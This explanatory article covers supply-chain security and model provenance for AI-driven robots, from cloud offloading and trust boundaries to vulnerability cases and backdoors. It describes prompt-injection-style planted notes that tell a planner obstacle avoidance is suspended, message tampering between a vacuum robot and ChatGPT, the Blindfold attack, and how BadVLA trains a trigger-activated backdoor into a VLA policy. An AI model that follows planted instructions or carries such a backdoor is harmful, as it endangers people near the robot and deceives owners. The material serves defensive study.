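# Supply-chain security and model provenance for AI-driven robots

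## How control is divided between a robot and remote computers

Supply-chain security for AI-driven robots means making sure that the models, software and commands that move a robot are the ones its owner meant to use. Part of this is model provenance, which is evidence of where a model came from, how it was changed afterwards, and which outputs it produced. Both matter more now that large neural networks drive robots. An older factory robot repeats movements that an engineer coded, using a computer in its own cabinet. A newer one takes an instruction in ordinary language, views the scene through cameras and computes its movements as it goes. Several models often share that computation, and whom the owner has to trust depends on where each part runs, which may be on another company's machines in another city.

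### Planner, policy and joint controller

Engineers commonly divide control of an AI-driven robot into three layers. The planner takes a goal, such as clearing a table, and breaks it into subtasks. The policy turns the current subtask and camera images into movements. The joint controller, usually a conventional program rather than a neural network, compares each joint's measured position with its target and corrects the motor. A robot plan, in the broad sense, is any model output that directs the robot, from a list of subtasks to a short sequence of motor commands.

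The layers run at very different rates. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the planning layer at a few updates a second and the action layer at hundreds. Joint controllers often run at about 1,000 updates a second (1 kHz). A slow planner need not delay the lower layers, because they keep working from the latest subtask until the next one arrives.

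For general-purpose robots, the policy is usually a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint state and outputs robot actions. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one, Physical Intelligence's π0. A vision encoder with 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) converts each of three camera images into 256 tokens, the units a language model works on. A language model with 2 billion parameters processes these 768 tokens together with about 32 tokens of instruction. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, then refines random noise into a series of movements in ten steps. Because the starting noise is random, the same images and instruction can produce slightly different movements on two runs, unless the operator fixes the noise.

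Other VLA models generate actions one number at a time, much as a chatbot generates words. Generating 50 actions for a two-armed robot with 14 joints therefore takes 700 passes through the network. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this method takes 327.6 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for π0's method.

Those 50 actions form an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that a policy produces in one run and the robot executes. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses K for the number of actions in a chunk and H for the number the robot executes before it switches to a newer chunk. With K = 10 and H = 5, the robot executes half of every chunk and discards the rest. A large H gives smooth motion and fewer runs of the model, but the robot acts on older pictures. If the robot stands still for L control steps while the model computes, the average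 age of the picture behind an action is (H − 1)/2 + L steps. Computing the next chunk while the robot is still moving removes the pause but leaves this average unchanged. If a new run starts as soon as the last one ends, the average becomes (3L − 1)/2, which is lower whenever L is smaller than H, but the model runs many more times.

### Why large models leave the robot

Delay makes a robot less accurate. Wen and colleagues tested three VLA models in simulation on targets moving at 10 centimetres a second. A delay of 100 milliseconds, in which the target moves one centimetre, cut success on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%. On a task with more room for error, success fell from 86.5% to 74.0%. A large model therefore needs a fast processor, and the fastest processors do not fit on a robot.

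The speed advantage of a remote chip depends on the model and the software around it. Jiang and colleagues calculate a best case. For each operation, they divide the amount of arithmetic by the chip's speed, divide the number of bytes moved by the memory bandwidth, and take the larger result. For each network transfer, they add the line's base delay to the time needed to send the data. Well-tuned software on a real chip reached 73% to 83% of the calculated speed. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of real systems. In the table, the Jetson Orin and Jetson Thor are Nvidia computers small enough for a robot to carry, and the other three are data-centre chips. DreamZero is a larger Nvidia model that generates video of the predicted future and derives its actions from that video.

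| Computer | π0, best case (Jiang and colleagues) | π0.5, measured (Pohland and colleagues) | DreamZero, measured (Pohland and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin AGX, 32 GB | – | about 440 ms | does not fit |
| Jetson Thor | 52.6 ms | 144 ms | 19.27 s |
| A100 | 16.2 ms | about 60 ms | 6.22 s |
| H100 | 6.2 ms | – | – |
| B100 | 3.2 ms | – | – |

Software accounts for part of the measured gap between Thor and the A100. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *上海AI独角兽，开源具身端侧推理引擎，延迟降至26ms* (September 2026) that an open-source program from Infinigence and two universities runs π0.5 on a Thor in under 26 milliseconds, down from 278. The program stores the weights as 8-bit numbers. Jiang and colleagues found that memory bandwidth limits the speed of π0 on a Thor, so using 8 bits per number instead of 16 should roughly halve their 52.6 milliseconds, and 26 is about what one would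 expect. A 2026 policy of this size no longer has to run on a remote computer for the sake of speed.

Network delay offsets part of the speed gained by using a remote chip. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a B100 reached over 5G returns π0's actions in 27.8 milliseconds, much sooner than a Thor on the robot. Over 4G it takes 73.0 milliseconds, and over 4G to a distant data centre 273.4 milliseconds, so the on-board computer is faster there.

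Power is the firmer constraint. Chiam and colleagues estimate that one current data-centre GPU (graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most neural networks) draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A Thor draws 40 to 130 watts. A humanoid robot carries about 2 kilowatt-hours of battery and uses a few hundred watts in normal motion. By their figures, the GPU alone would drain the battery in about an hour and a half, not "in minutes" as they write, but that is still too short for a working shift.

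Sharing a server also lowers hardware costs. A robot's own computer sits idle whenever the robot does, but a shared server can switch to other robots. Pohland and colleagues ran four π0.5 requests together on one A100 in 158 milliseconds, slightly longer than a Thor needs for one request. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a shared GPU requires a smaller amount of advanced silicon per robot than on-board chips once it serves about seven robots, and less memory per robot once it serves about five.

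### What the Microsoft study measured

Pohland and colleagues, from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, published their measurements in March 2026. Microsoft Research described the work that September in a blog post, *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics* (2026), arguing that moving inference (running a trained model) off the robot can improve task success. The data support this, but it matters which on-board computer is used for comparison.

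The team used three robots: a pair of SO-101 arms at about $300 each, a $2,000 wheeled TurtleBot 4, and a $25,000 Stretch 3, which has wheels and a gripper. They ran mapping, planning, navigation and manipulation on three sizes of Jetson, two kinds of nearby server and an A100 in Microsoft's cloud, connecting the robots by Wi-Fi and private 5G. When comparing on-board computers with the A100, they repeated each task twenty times and kept the network's round-trip time under 15 milliseconds.

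Without DreamZero, the full set of programs needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, too much for the 32-gigabyte Orin on-board computer. Building a map from 30 seconds of video took 59% longer on a Thor, the stronger on-board computer, than on the A100 server, and 383% longer on the Orin. In the manipulation test, one arm had to hand a roll of tape to the other, which then put it in a box. The robot succeeded in 80% of attempts with either the A100 or the Thor, but in 30% with the Orin. With the Orin, the robot ran out of actions before the next chunk was ready, so the arms moved jerkily and fumbled the tape.

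The Thor's remaining drawback is its drain on the battery. The authors estimate that the Stretch would run several hours longer if its on-board GPU were replaced with a 6-watt board that only relays data. They calculated this from measured power draw and did not test it by running a battery down.

When a nearby DGX Spark workstation handled the offloaded computation, added network delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way lowered success on the tape task from 80% to 70%. If the team again ran twenty attempts, the difference is two attempts, which is weak evidence for a general rule. Bandwidth was a clearer problem. Three cameras sending uncompressed-quality video used about 100 megabits a second for one robot, and compressing the stream to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second lowered accuracy. Pohland and colleagues conclude that no single placement of computation suits every robot, and current products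 support that conclusion.

### Four ways to divide the work

Some makers run every model on the robot. According to Chiam and colleagues, the humanoid maker Figure does this with its Helix model. Google DeepMind also offers a VLA model that runs on the robot, because many robots have to work without network delay or without a connection at all (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), recommends placing a reasoning model above it and, below it, low-level controllers that handle collision-free motion, balance and force. Even a robot that runs everything on board may therefore hold several models from several suppliers.

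This arrangement suits home robots because their maker does not run the customer's network. Chiam and colleagues expect Sunday, the company behind a home robot called Memo, to favour models that fit on a small computer at first, because its early jobs are narrow. One such job is folding laundry. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that Memo succeeded in 99.1% of 785 attempts in unfamiliar homes, by the company's own grading, with a median time of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment. Chiam and colleagues think that as the work broadens, companies like Sunday will settle on whatever mix of on-board and remote computing pays best.

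Others move the policy itself to a policy server, a computer off the robot that receives observations and sends back actions or plans. Because the movements themselves cross the network, the robot stalls if they arrive late. Chiam and colleagues report that Physical Intelligence runs π0.7, with 5 billion parameters, on a single H100 chip. DreamZero, with 14 billion, needs two of Nvidia's GB200 chips to reach about seven runs a second. Each DreamZero run covers 1.6 seconds of motion. When Chiam and colleagues served seven simulated robots from one newer B300 chip and assumed a 10-millisecond round trip, 99% of the answers arrived within 1.16 seconds. They had cut the model's refinement to a single step without the retraining this normally involves, so the test shows how fast the server responds but not how well a robot would perform. They also call for timeouts and a simple fallback controller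 on the robot for when the connection fails.

In a third arrangement, only the planning runs on remote computers. Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes text, images, video and audio and outputs text. Parada says ER 2 works out the steps of a task, directs a separate VLA model to carry them out, and tracks progress over several minutes and hundreds of decisions until the task is done. Customers use it through an online interface and need no hardware of their own to run it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner is built on a general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and customers must not use it in safety-critical work such as healthcare or transport. The robot receives a small amount of text that a person can read, but the weights that produced it stay with Google.

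A single model can also be split between two machines. *RoboECC* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divided a VLA model between a Jetson on the robot and an A100 in the cloud, with the early layers on one and the later layers on the other. The first machine sends the second a block of intermediate numbers that no person can read as an instruction. At one split point, the block was 102 kilobytes and took 9.9 milliseconds to send at 10 megabytes a second, or 99.6 milliseconds at one megabyte a second. The system therefore predicts the bandwidth and moves the split point when the bandwidth changes, and both machines keep copies of the layers around that point.

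With the model OpenVLA, this split cut the time per step on an Orin from 1,119 milliseconds to 354. Running everything in the cloud took 151 milliseconds, although that figure appears to exclude network time. The split reduced the cloud's load only modestly, from 14.1 gigabytes to 12.1. Jiang and colleagues modelled a split with the language model on a server and the action expert on a Thor. They found it slower than the server alone in every case, because the robot first has to download the language model's intermediate results, which takes 257.7 milliseconds over 5G.

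Control can shift between the robot and remote computers during a single task. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) pairs a VLA model in the cloud with a very small predictor on the robot, which supplies some of the actions instead of the VLA. In a simulated test of five instructions in a row, this removed 45.3% of the calls to the large model, while success fell only from 69.0% to 67.6%. Because the two models take turns controlling the same arm, a record that names only the large one is wrong part of the time.

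### A harmful movement in a warehouse

Suppose a robot moves goods in a warehouse. About every ten seconds, it receives a subtask in text from a planner that another company hosts. Every second, a VLA policy on the robot produces a chunk of 50 actions, which the robot executes at 50 Hz, or one every 20 milliseconds. The joint controller runs at 1 kHz, so it makes 20 corrections per action. The arm then makes a harmful movement, and the owner asks which model the command came from.

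If the movement lasted a fifth of a second, it consisted of ten actions, from one chunk or two, and 200 corrections by the joint controller. Even if the policy needed no time to compute, the last action in a chunk would be based on a camera image 0.98 seconds old, and the subtask behind it could be ten seconds old. The planner may have sent a bad subtask, the policy may have turned a good one into a bad movement, or the joint controller may have failed to follow a harmless chunk. To tell which happened, the owner has to compare files and messages that different parties made at different times. The owner can do much of this comparison with two tools from cryptography.

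A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing any bit, even in one weight of a 14-gigabyte model, gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. The widely used function SHA-256 reduces a file of any length to 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Its designers also intended it to be infeasible to find two different files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash. The warehouse owner can therefore check the policy file on the robot by hashing it and comparing the result with the value the supplier published. Someone who can replace both the file and the published hash can still defeat this check.

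A digital signature ties a file or message to the holder of a key. The signer generates two linked numbers, keeps one as the private key and publishes the other as the public key. To sign a message, the signer's program typically hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one bit has changed. Forging a signature without the private key should be infeasible, so a signature can be trusted only if the signer keeps that key secret and the checker has the right public key. If the planner's host signs each subtask, the warehouse owner can show that the text came from someone with the host's key, but not which model produced it, because the host could sign any model's output in the same way.

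## Trust boundaries between the cloud, the network and the robot

The warehouse owner depends on the planner's host and on whoever supplies the policy file, runs the wireless network or has keys to the building. A trust boundary is a point where data, code or commands pass from the control of one party or component to that of another. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places a boundary wherever information moves into a part of the system with more power over decisions or motion. For example, a sentence printed on a box is harmless as part of a picture, but it crosses a trust boundary if the planner treats it as an instruction.

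A network edge is where one network meets another, such as the router between the warehouse and the internet. Many trust boundaries are at a network edge, but some are inside a single machine. When the robot loads a policy file from its own disk, it starts acting on numbers that another company produced, and a firewall at the router has no effect on that.

Safety limits differ from trust boundaries because they apply to every command, no matter who sent it. A robot can enforce a maximum arm speed without identifying the sender, but an intruder can still make the arm load the wrong goods while staying under that speed.

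### Four layers of risk

In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run large models, and sorted the risks into four layers. The foundation model layer is the model, including its weights and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust it). The embodied system layer is everything inside one robot, from perception to movement. The supporting ecosystem layer covers network links, cloud services, outside tools and the software supply chain. The governance layer covers accountability, regulation and effects on society.

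They assign each risk to the layer where it enters, even if the harm appears elsewhere. A poisoned VLA model belongs to the model layer and a tampered software package to the ecosystem layer, although both may cause the same bad movement. Liu and colleagues similarly classify each attack by the first boundary it breaks. Classifying risks this way is useful to the warehouse owner because, as Gong and colleagues point out, a monitor that blocks unsafe motions does not remove a poisoned model or stop a compromised service from sending more unsafe commands.

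However, the layers are too coarse for tracing a single message. A policy server and its Wi-Fi link both belong to the ecosystem layer, though different people may control them. No robot data crosses into the governance layer. Governance instead needs evidence, but Gong and colleagues found that current robots often lack unified records of where models came from, how they changed and what they did while running.

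### One image out, one plan back

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) maps the data flows of a ground robot that works with a nearby server and a language model in another company's cloud. It identifies six places where data crosses a boundary. The map fits the warehouse robot if a server in the building sits between the robot and the planner.

Anyone who can put an object or a printed sign in front of the camera can change what the robot sees, and the main protection is control over who enters the building. Normally, only the robot's casing protects the cable that carries frames from the camera to the robot's computer. Nagaraja and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a device inserted into that connection changed frames before any software could check them.

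The robot sends the image over Wi-Fi to the server in the building. Someone within range could try to alter the image or set up a false access point, but Wi-Fi encryption and an authenticated connection normally prevent both. The server adds the operator's instruction, notes from earlier steps and perhaps a picture from a wall camera. A login protects the instruction unless someone has stolen the operator's password. The wall camera may have no protection, so an attacker could substitute another video source.

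The request then leaves the building for the planner's host. An attacker who corrupts the address lookup could redirect the request to a fake server, unless the building's server checks the host's certificate (a signed statement of who owns a public key). The host can read the whole request and choose which model answers it. That model may consult outside services. If someone has planted a note in a database saying that obstacle avoidance is suspended in one zone, the planner may follow it. This exchange doesn't pass through the building's server, so the owner has to rely on the host's filtering.

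The plan comes back over the same connection, and the building's server turns it into commands. Encryption protects the plan in transit, but in the architecture that Nagaraja and colleagues modelled, no component independently checks whether the plan is safe. They analysed a design and did not test a robot, and a product with such a check would be better protected.

The commands travel to the robot by radio, and an attacker could try to alter them, resend old ones or jam the signal. Authentication protects against alteration, but the robot needs a fallback for jamming. On the robot, middleware, the software that passes messages between programs, delivers the commands to the motor controllers. Access rules should determine which programs may send them. Gong and colleagues cite research showing that flaws in SROS2, the security tools for the widely used middleware ROS 2, could make those rules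 ineffective.

### The LeRobot flaw

LeRobot is an open-source robotics library from the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes a setup in which a client program on the robot streams observations to a policy server and receives action chunks in return. A vulnerability, CVE-2026-25874, exposed both the client and the server to attack.

LeRobot's policy server and robot client exchanged data using pickle, a Python format that can include instructions that run when the receiver unpacks the data. Neither program checked who had sent the data, and the connection was not encrypted. An attacker who could reach the policy server over the network could therefore run any program on it. The robot client unpacked the server's replies in the same way, so a false server could run any program on the computer controlling the robot.

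VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) also lists a score of 9.8 under an older version of the scoring system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in an assessment attached to MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total. An intruder on the policy server could change the model in memory without changing the file on disk, so the file's hash would still match the published value.

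The Hacker News reports that a researcher using the name chenpinji reported the flaw to LeRobot's maintainers in December 2025. They acknowledged it in January and said that this part of the code needed to be almost entirely rewritten. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said the team had not focused on deployment security because LeRobot had mainly been a research tool. Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck found the same flaw independently. He noted the irony that Hugging Face had created Safetensors, a file format for model weights, because pickle is dangerous.

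The flaw affects versions up to 0.5.1, and the maintainers planned to fix it in 0.6.0. Version 0.6.0 came out on 7 July 2026, but its release announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), does not mention the flaw. Nine days later, OSV's database entry, *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version and identified no code change as the fix. The fix may well be in 0.6.0, but an owner should check the code before relying on the version number.

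Replacing pickle would solve only part of the problem. OpenTau, another robot-learning toolkit, connects robots to a model server using Protocol Buffers, a format that carries data but no code. Without authentication, a stranger could still use that format to send the robot false actions. Authentication is also insufficient on its own, because a compromised server could use pickle to take over the robot's computer.

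### Altered messages to a vacuum robot

Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, studied what an attacker could do between a vacuum robot and its cloud model. They worked first in simulation, then with a tabletop set-up, and finally with a commercial vacuum robot to which they added a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer), object-detection software and a connection to ChatGPT. The attacker in their experiments could read, insert and change messages in both directions.

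Researchers ran four attacks on each of three versions of ChatGPT. Two altered the model's input and two altered its output. The attacks bypassed safety rules, overrode motor commands and gave the user false reports.

The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes the same two kinds of tampering, and the difference matters for provenance. If the attacker removes an obstacle from the request, the model itself produces the dangerous command. A record that correctly names the model would mislead an investigator unless it also included the input. If the attacker instead replaces a safe reply, such as a command to stop cleaning, with a harmful one, the model has behaved correctly but the robot never receives its answer, so switching to a safer model would not help.

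The study assumes that the attacker can already change the messages. Connections to commercial models are normally encrypted, so an attacker would first have to get around the encryption, perhaps by making the robot accept a false certificate. The experiments therefore show how much damage is possible after that step, but little about how often attackers could manage it.

### The Unitree takeover

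In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain full control of the computer that moves a G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that one attack started over Bluetooth. The robot accepted the first set-up messages from any nearby device, without pairing. Later steps required a secret key, but Unitree's cloud service released a robot's key material to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. A memory error in the Wi-Fi set-up program then let the attacker take control.

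The other attack worked over the local network. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), it combined an entry point that required no login, a badly protected key and a flaw in the handling of uploaded files.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that firmware released on 1 September blocks the Bluetooth attack, although Laflamme has not tested it. Laflamme says one hacked robot could pass the attack to the next, after trying this with two robots in one room. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of four Unitree models, which other researchers disclosed in September 2025.

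In the G1 attack, a mistake in a cloud account service was enough to expose the robot. The attack did not involve a remote planner, so running every model on board would not have prevented it. An intruder who controls the movement computer can also send motor commands without using the planner or the policy, so the owner may find that no model was responsible for a harmful movement.

### What an authenticated connection settles

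The usual protection for messages is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects websites. When the robot connects, the server presents a certificate that links its name to a public key and is signed by an authority the robot already accepts. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key by signing data from this exchange. With mutual authentication, the robot does the same with its own certificate. The two sides also agree on temporary secret keys, which they use to encrypt every message and add a check value that nobody without the keys can compute.

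Each side can then verify which key holder it is talking to and that the messages arrived unaltered. TLS also rejects messages repeated within the same connection. If LeRobot had required mutual authentication, strangers could not have reached the unpacking code. Properly checked TLS would also have stopped anyone from changing the vacuum robot's messages in transit.

Authentication identifies a sender but does not decide what that sender may do. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in Shark robot vacuums, each of which had a valid certificate for Amazon's cloud. A researcher, tokay0, found that he could use a certificate extracted from one vacuum to send commands to others in the same cloud region, and he controlled a second vacuum he had bought this way. The service could identify the sender, but it gave every vacuum too many permissions. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the flaw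 in its cloud in July 2026. Tom's Hardware compares the flaw with an earlier authorisation flaw that exposed the camera feeds, audio and floor plans of roughly 6,700 DJI vacuums.

Neither authentication nor the host's signature shows which model computed a message. The planner's host often keeps its certificate on a gateway that passes requests to many other machines, so the robot would see the same valid certificate even if an intruder changed the model behind it. Nagaraja and colleagues note that the cloud service in their design offers no cryptographic proof of which output its model generated.

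A recorded TLS session also cannot prove to an insurer or a court which side wrote a message, because both sides share the temporary keys and either could have fabricated it. Digitally signing each subtask would solve this, provided someone keeps the signed messages. In the architecture that Nagaraja and colleagues studied, no component kept signed logs.

### Cloud and on-board execution

Running a model in the cloud puts the provider and the network between the robot's cameras and its motors. The provider can see images of the warehouse and change the model without the owner noticing. An intruder in the provider's systems might reach many customers' robots at once. But the provider can also repair a flaw for every customer without their having to install anything, as with SharkNinja's fix and Unitree's ownership check. Someone who steals a robot also doesn't get the model's weights.

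When the model runs on the robot, attackers can't alter requests and replies in transit to and from a remote model, and the owner can hash the file the robot uses. But that file may already be poisoned when it arrives from the supplier, and anyone who controls the update channel or opens the robot's casing can replace it. Nagaraja and colleagues say that moving the language model on board merges two of the crossings on their map. Because they exclude attacks on the model's supply chain, the map makes this move look safer than it is.

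New figures suggest that remote and nearby attacks are a greater danger than physical access. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 flaws assessed over a network or from nearby, while only eight required touching the hardware, though researchers may look for remote flaws more often. There was confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot-specific flaws, about half, compared with 90% for AI software. This somewhat favours using the cloud, where the provider applies the fixes.

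Robots that run their own models still have wireless connections. On Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open the control page without a login and steer the robot, and no fix was available when the Spanish agency INCIBE published its warning. For the warehouse, keeping the policy on the robot means fewer outsiders can change a movement as it happens. But the owner then has to manage updates and control who can touch the robot, and a small company may do this worse than a cloud provider would.

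### Local checks on remote commands

The robot can limit the damage from a bad command without knowing where the command came from. The simplest check compares each command with fixed limits on speed, force and the area where the robot may move. A command outside those limits never reaches the motors, whether an attacker sent it or the planner made a mistake.

The robot needs a separate check for old commands, because a movement that was safe a minute ago may now hit someone. The sender can number each command and attach the time of the observation it was based on. The robot rejects any command whose number it has already used or whose observation is older than a set limit. A signature or an authenticated connection has to protect the number and the time, or an attacker could change them.

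A timeout tells the robot what to do when no new message arrives. In the warehouse, a chunk of 50 actions runs out after one second, so the arm stops soon after the policy stops producing actions. A text subtask has no set duration, so the policy could keep working on it long after the planner stops sending messages. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that a robot without a fail-safe may repeat its last action indefinitely when someone jams the link. The right response to a timeout depends on the robot, since an arm can usually hold still but a walking robot falls over if it cuts power to its motors.

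For a robot on the move, even a short delay puts a command in the wrong place. Yang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncShield*, correct for this with a small program on the robot. It keeps a record of the robot's recent positions and headings. When a path arrives from the cloud, the program looks up where the robot was when it took the picture and converts each point p on the path:

p_now = T_now⁻¹ · T_then · p_then

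T is the robot's position and heading at a given moment. T_then converts the point from the robot's old viewpoint to a fixed map, and T_now⁻¹ converts it from the map to the robot's current viewpoint. If a robot drives straight at one metre a second and receives a point that was two metres ahead 0.6 seconds ago, the program moves the point to 1.4 metres ahead.

A small neural network then chooses a nearby target from the corrected path and 144 distance readings from a laser scanner. Training rewarded it for following the path and penalized it for coming too close to obstacles. Yang and colleagues tested the system in 600 simulated runs with irregular delays, lost messages and short outages. It reached the goal in 76.7% of them, compared with 16.7% when the robot followed the cloud's path directly. Success fell to 36.7% without the position correction and to 23.3% without the obstacle penalty.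 They also tested a Unitree Go2 robot dog with three cloud models, making 20 attempts with each. Adding the program raised the number of successes from 19 to 51 out of 60.

These tests covered delay but not attacks. The obstacle avoidance should still help against a malicious path, since it uses the robot's own scanner. But the position correction relies on each message's timestamp, so a dishonest sender could shift the path by sending a false timestamp. The obstacle penalty also only trains the robot to tend to avoid obstacles, and the failed runs show that this doesn't guarantee it will.

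*VbotNav-0* (2026) gives the cloud less authority. The remote model supplies only guidance, and a policy on the robot combines it with fresh observations to choose each movement. If several pieces of guidance are available, the robot uses the one based on the newest observation, so guidance that arrives late from an older observation does not replace it. This is the intended behavior, and the team does not claim to have verified the ordering or the fallback in deployment.

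Checks on individual commands can miss a harmful sequence. Gong and colleagues describe an attack, Blindfold, that breaks a malicious goal into actions that each look harmless and adds other actions to disguise the goal. The checks must also run on a computer that the attacker does not control, because an intruder with full control of the G1's movement computer could switch off any check running there. Industrial robots commonly keep their speed limits and emergency stop in a separate safety controller, so that a fault in the main program cannot disable them.

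## How a compromised model or component gets into a robot

By the time a policy file reaches the warehouse robot, one organisation may have recorded the training data, another trained the model, and others adapted, converted and stored it. These organisations form the model's supply chain. The software and hardware around the model have supply chains too. An attacker at any point in any of these chains can influence the robot without entering the owner's network.

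An attacker who tampers with a model often wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger may be an object on a shelf or a word in an instruction. Without it the model works normally, so the owner's acceptance tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

### From training data to hardware

Most VLA models learn by imitating demonstrations, which pair camera images and an instruction with the correct movements. One large collection, Open X-Embodiment, pools about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot. Li, Yin and colleagues warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) that developers typically draw on many sources that may be unvetted. A contributor could slip in recordings where the arm moves wrongly whenever a certain object is in view.

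The company that trains the base model has more power, because it controls the data, the training method and the finished weights. According to Li and colleagues, developers who adapt a model to robots usually change its vision encoder little or not at all, so a backdoor in a popular encoder could spread to many products.

Another supplier may then fine-tune the base model, meaning train it further for a particular robot or job. The supplier can make an adapter instead of changing all the weights. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores a compact correction that the user adds to the base weights. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and users often deploy them after only a quick test, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). Hidden behaviour is hard to recognise by inspecting the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning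 Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes attackers merging a malicious adapter with a useful one to produce an adapter with the abilities of both.

Before installing the model, an engineer usually converts it to suit the robot's chip and may round the weights to 8 bits or fewer. A malicious conversion tool could change the weights during this step. Even a correct conversion produces a file with a new hash, so the owner can't check it against the original hash and has to repeat the conversion or trust whoever did it. An attacker could also train a model to behave normally until someone rounds its weights.

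Publishers often upload the finished model file to a model hub, a website where users download models. Someone who breaks into the hub could replace the file, and someone who steals the publisher's password could release a malicious version under the publisher's name. A file in pickle, the format behind the LeRobot flaw, can also run malicious code on the computer that loads it.

Robots also depend on ordinary software packages. Gong and colleagues cite a demonstration by Sakib and colleagues in which a trojanized package (one with hidden malicious code) for the SROS2 security tools leaks the robot's security credentials. An attacker who has these credentials can pose as one of the robot's own programs and send any command that program is allowed to send, without tampering with a model.

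An update service can replace models and software on every robot in a fleet. Whoever controls it can send out a malicious version, or hold back a security fix so that the robots keep running a version with a known flaw.

Hardware is the hardest part for the owner to inspect. An owner who hashes the policy file on the robot relies on the robot's own computer, and a tampered computer could report the correct hash while running different weights.

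### Altered files and poisoned originals

Whether a record of origin can expose an attack depends on when the tampering took place. If someone changes a file after the publisher releases it, comparing hashes or checking the publisher's signature normally reveals the change. This applies to a model swapped on a hub and to a trojanized package made from a genuine one.

A poisoned original is a model that is already malicious when it is released. The publisher may be dishonest or may have unknowingly trained the model on bad data, or an intruder may have broken into the publisher's systems and tampered with the model before release. Every copy matches the published hash and carries a valid signature, so even a complete record of the model's origin does not reveal the problem.

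A record of origin can still limit the damage after someone finds a backdoor in a base model, because owners can use the record to look up which of their robots run a model derived from it. The record doesn't help them detect the backdoor before then.

A robot can contain both clean and poisoned parts, so the owner has to check each one separately. The planner's weights may be exactly what their maker published while the adapter or prompt used with them is poisoned. In the experiments that follow, the attacker finishes tampering with the component before the owner receives it, and the component would match the supplier's release if the owner compared them.

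### A backdoor in a VLA policy

*BadVLA* (2025) presents what it calls the first backdoor attack designed for VLA models. In its scenario, the attacker is an outside company that trains a model for a customer. Starting from an open model, the attacker first trains the vision part to represent normal images as before but images containing the trigger very differently. The attacker then freezes the vision part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations only, so the rest learns to act well on normal images but never learns what to do with the representation that the trigger produces.

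The main tests used OpenVLA on four groups of simulated tabletop tasks, with a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick as the trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoored model succeeded in 93% to 100% of attempts, about the same as the clean model's 95% to 98%. With the trigger in view, it failed every attempt in ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and task group, and succeeded in 5% of attempts in the other two. The clean model still succeeded at least 93% of the time with the same triggers in view, so the objects alone did not cause the failures.

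The attack success rates in the paper, which average 96% to 98% for the three triggers, combine both effects:

attack success = min(1, (1 − S_trigger / B_trigger) × (S_normal / B_normal))

S is the backdoored model's success rate and B is the clean model's, each measured with or without the trigger. On the longest tasks, the model with the pixel-block backdoor failed every attempt with the trigger and succeeded in 95.0% of attempts without it, compared with 96.7% for the clean model. Its score is therefore 95.0 / 96.7, or 98.2%. Two simpler poisoning methods scored zero because their models failed even without the trigger, which any acceptance test would have exposed.

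Further training by the customer may not remove a backdoor. When the researchers fine-tuned backdoored models on a different group of tasks, normal success was 70% to 100%, and the attack scored 71% to 100%. The attack score falls when normal success falls, so a low score does not mean that the backdoor faded. The lowest score, 71.2%, is what the formula gives if the robot fails every triggered attempt and its normal success is 70.0% instead of 98.3%. Compressing the camera images or adding noise to them did not stop the attack either.

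The attacker could make the robot fail but could not choose how. In the triggered runs, the arm started normally, then drifted off course and missed its grasp. The authors tested only in simulation and left attacks that aim for a specific harmful movement to later work.

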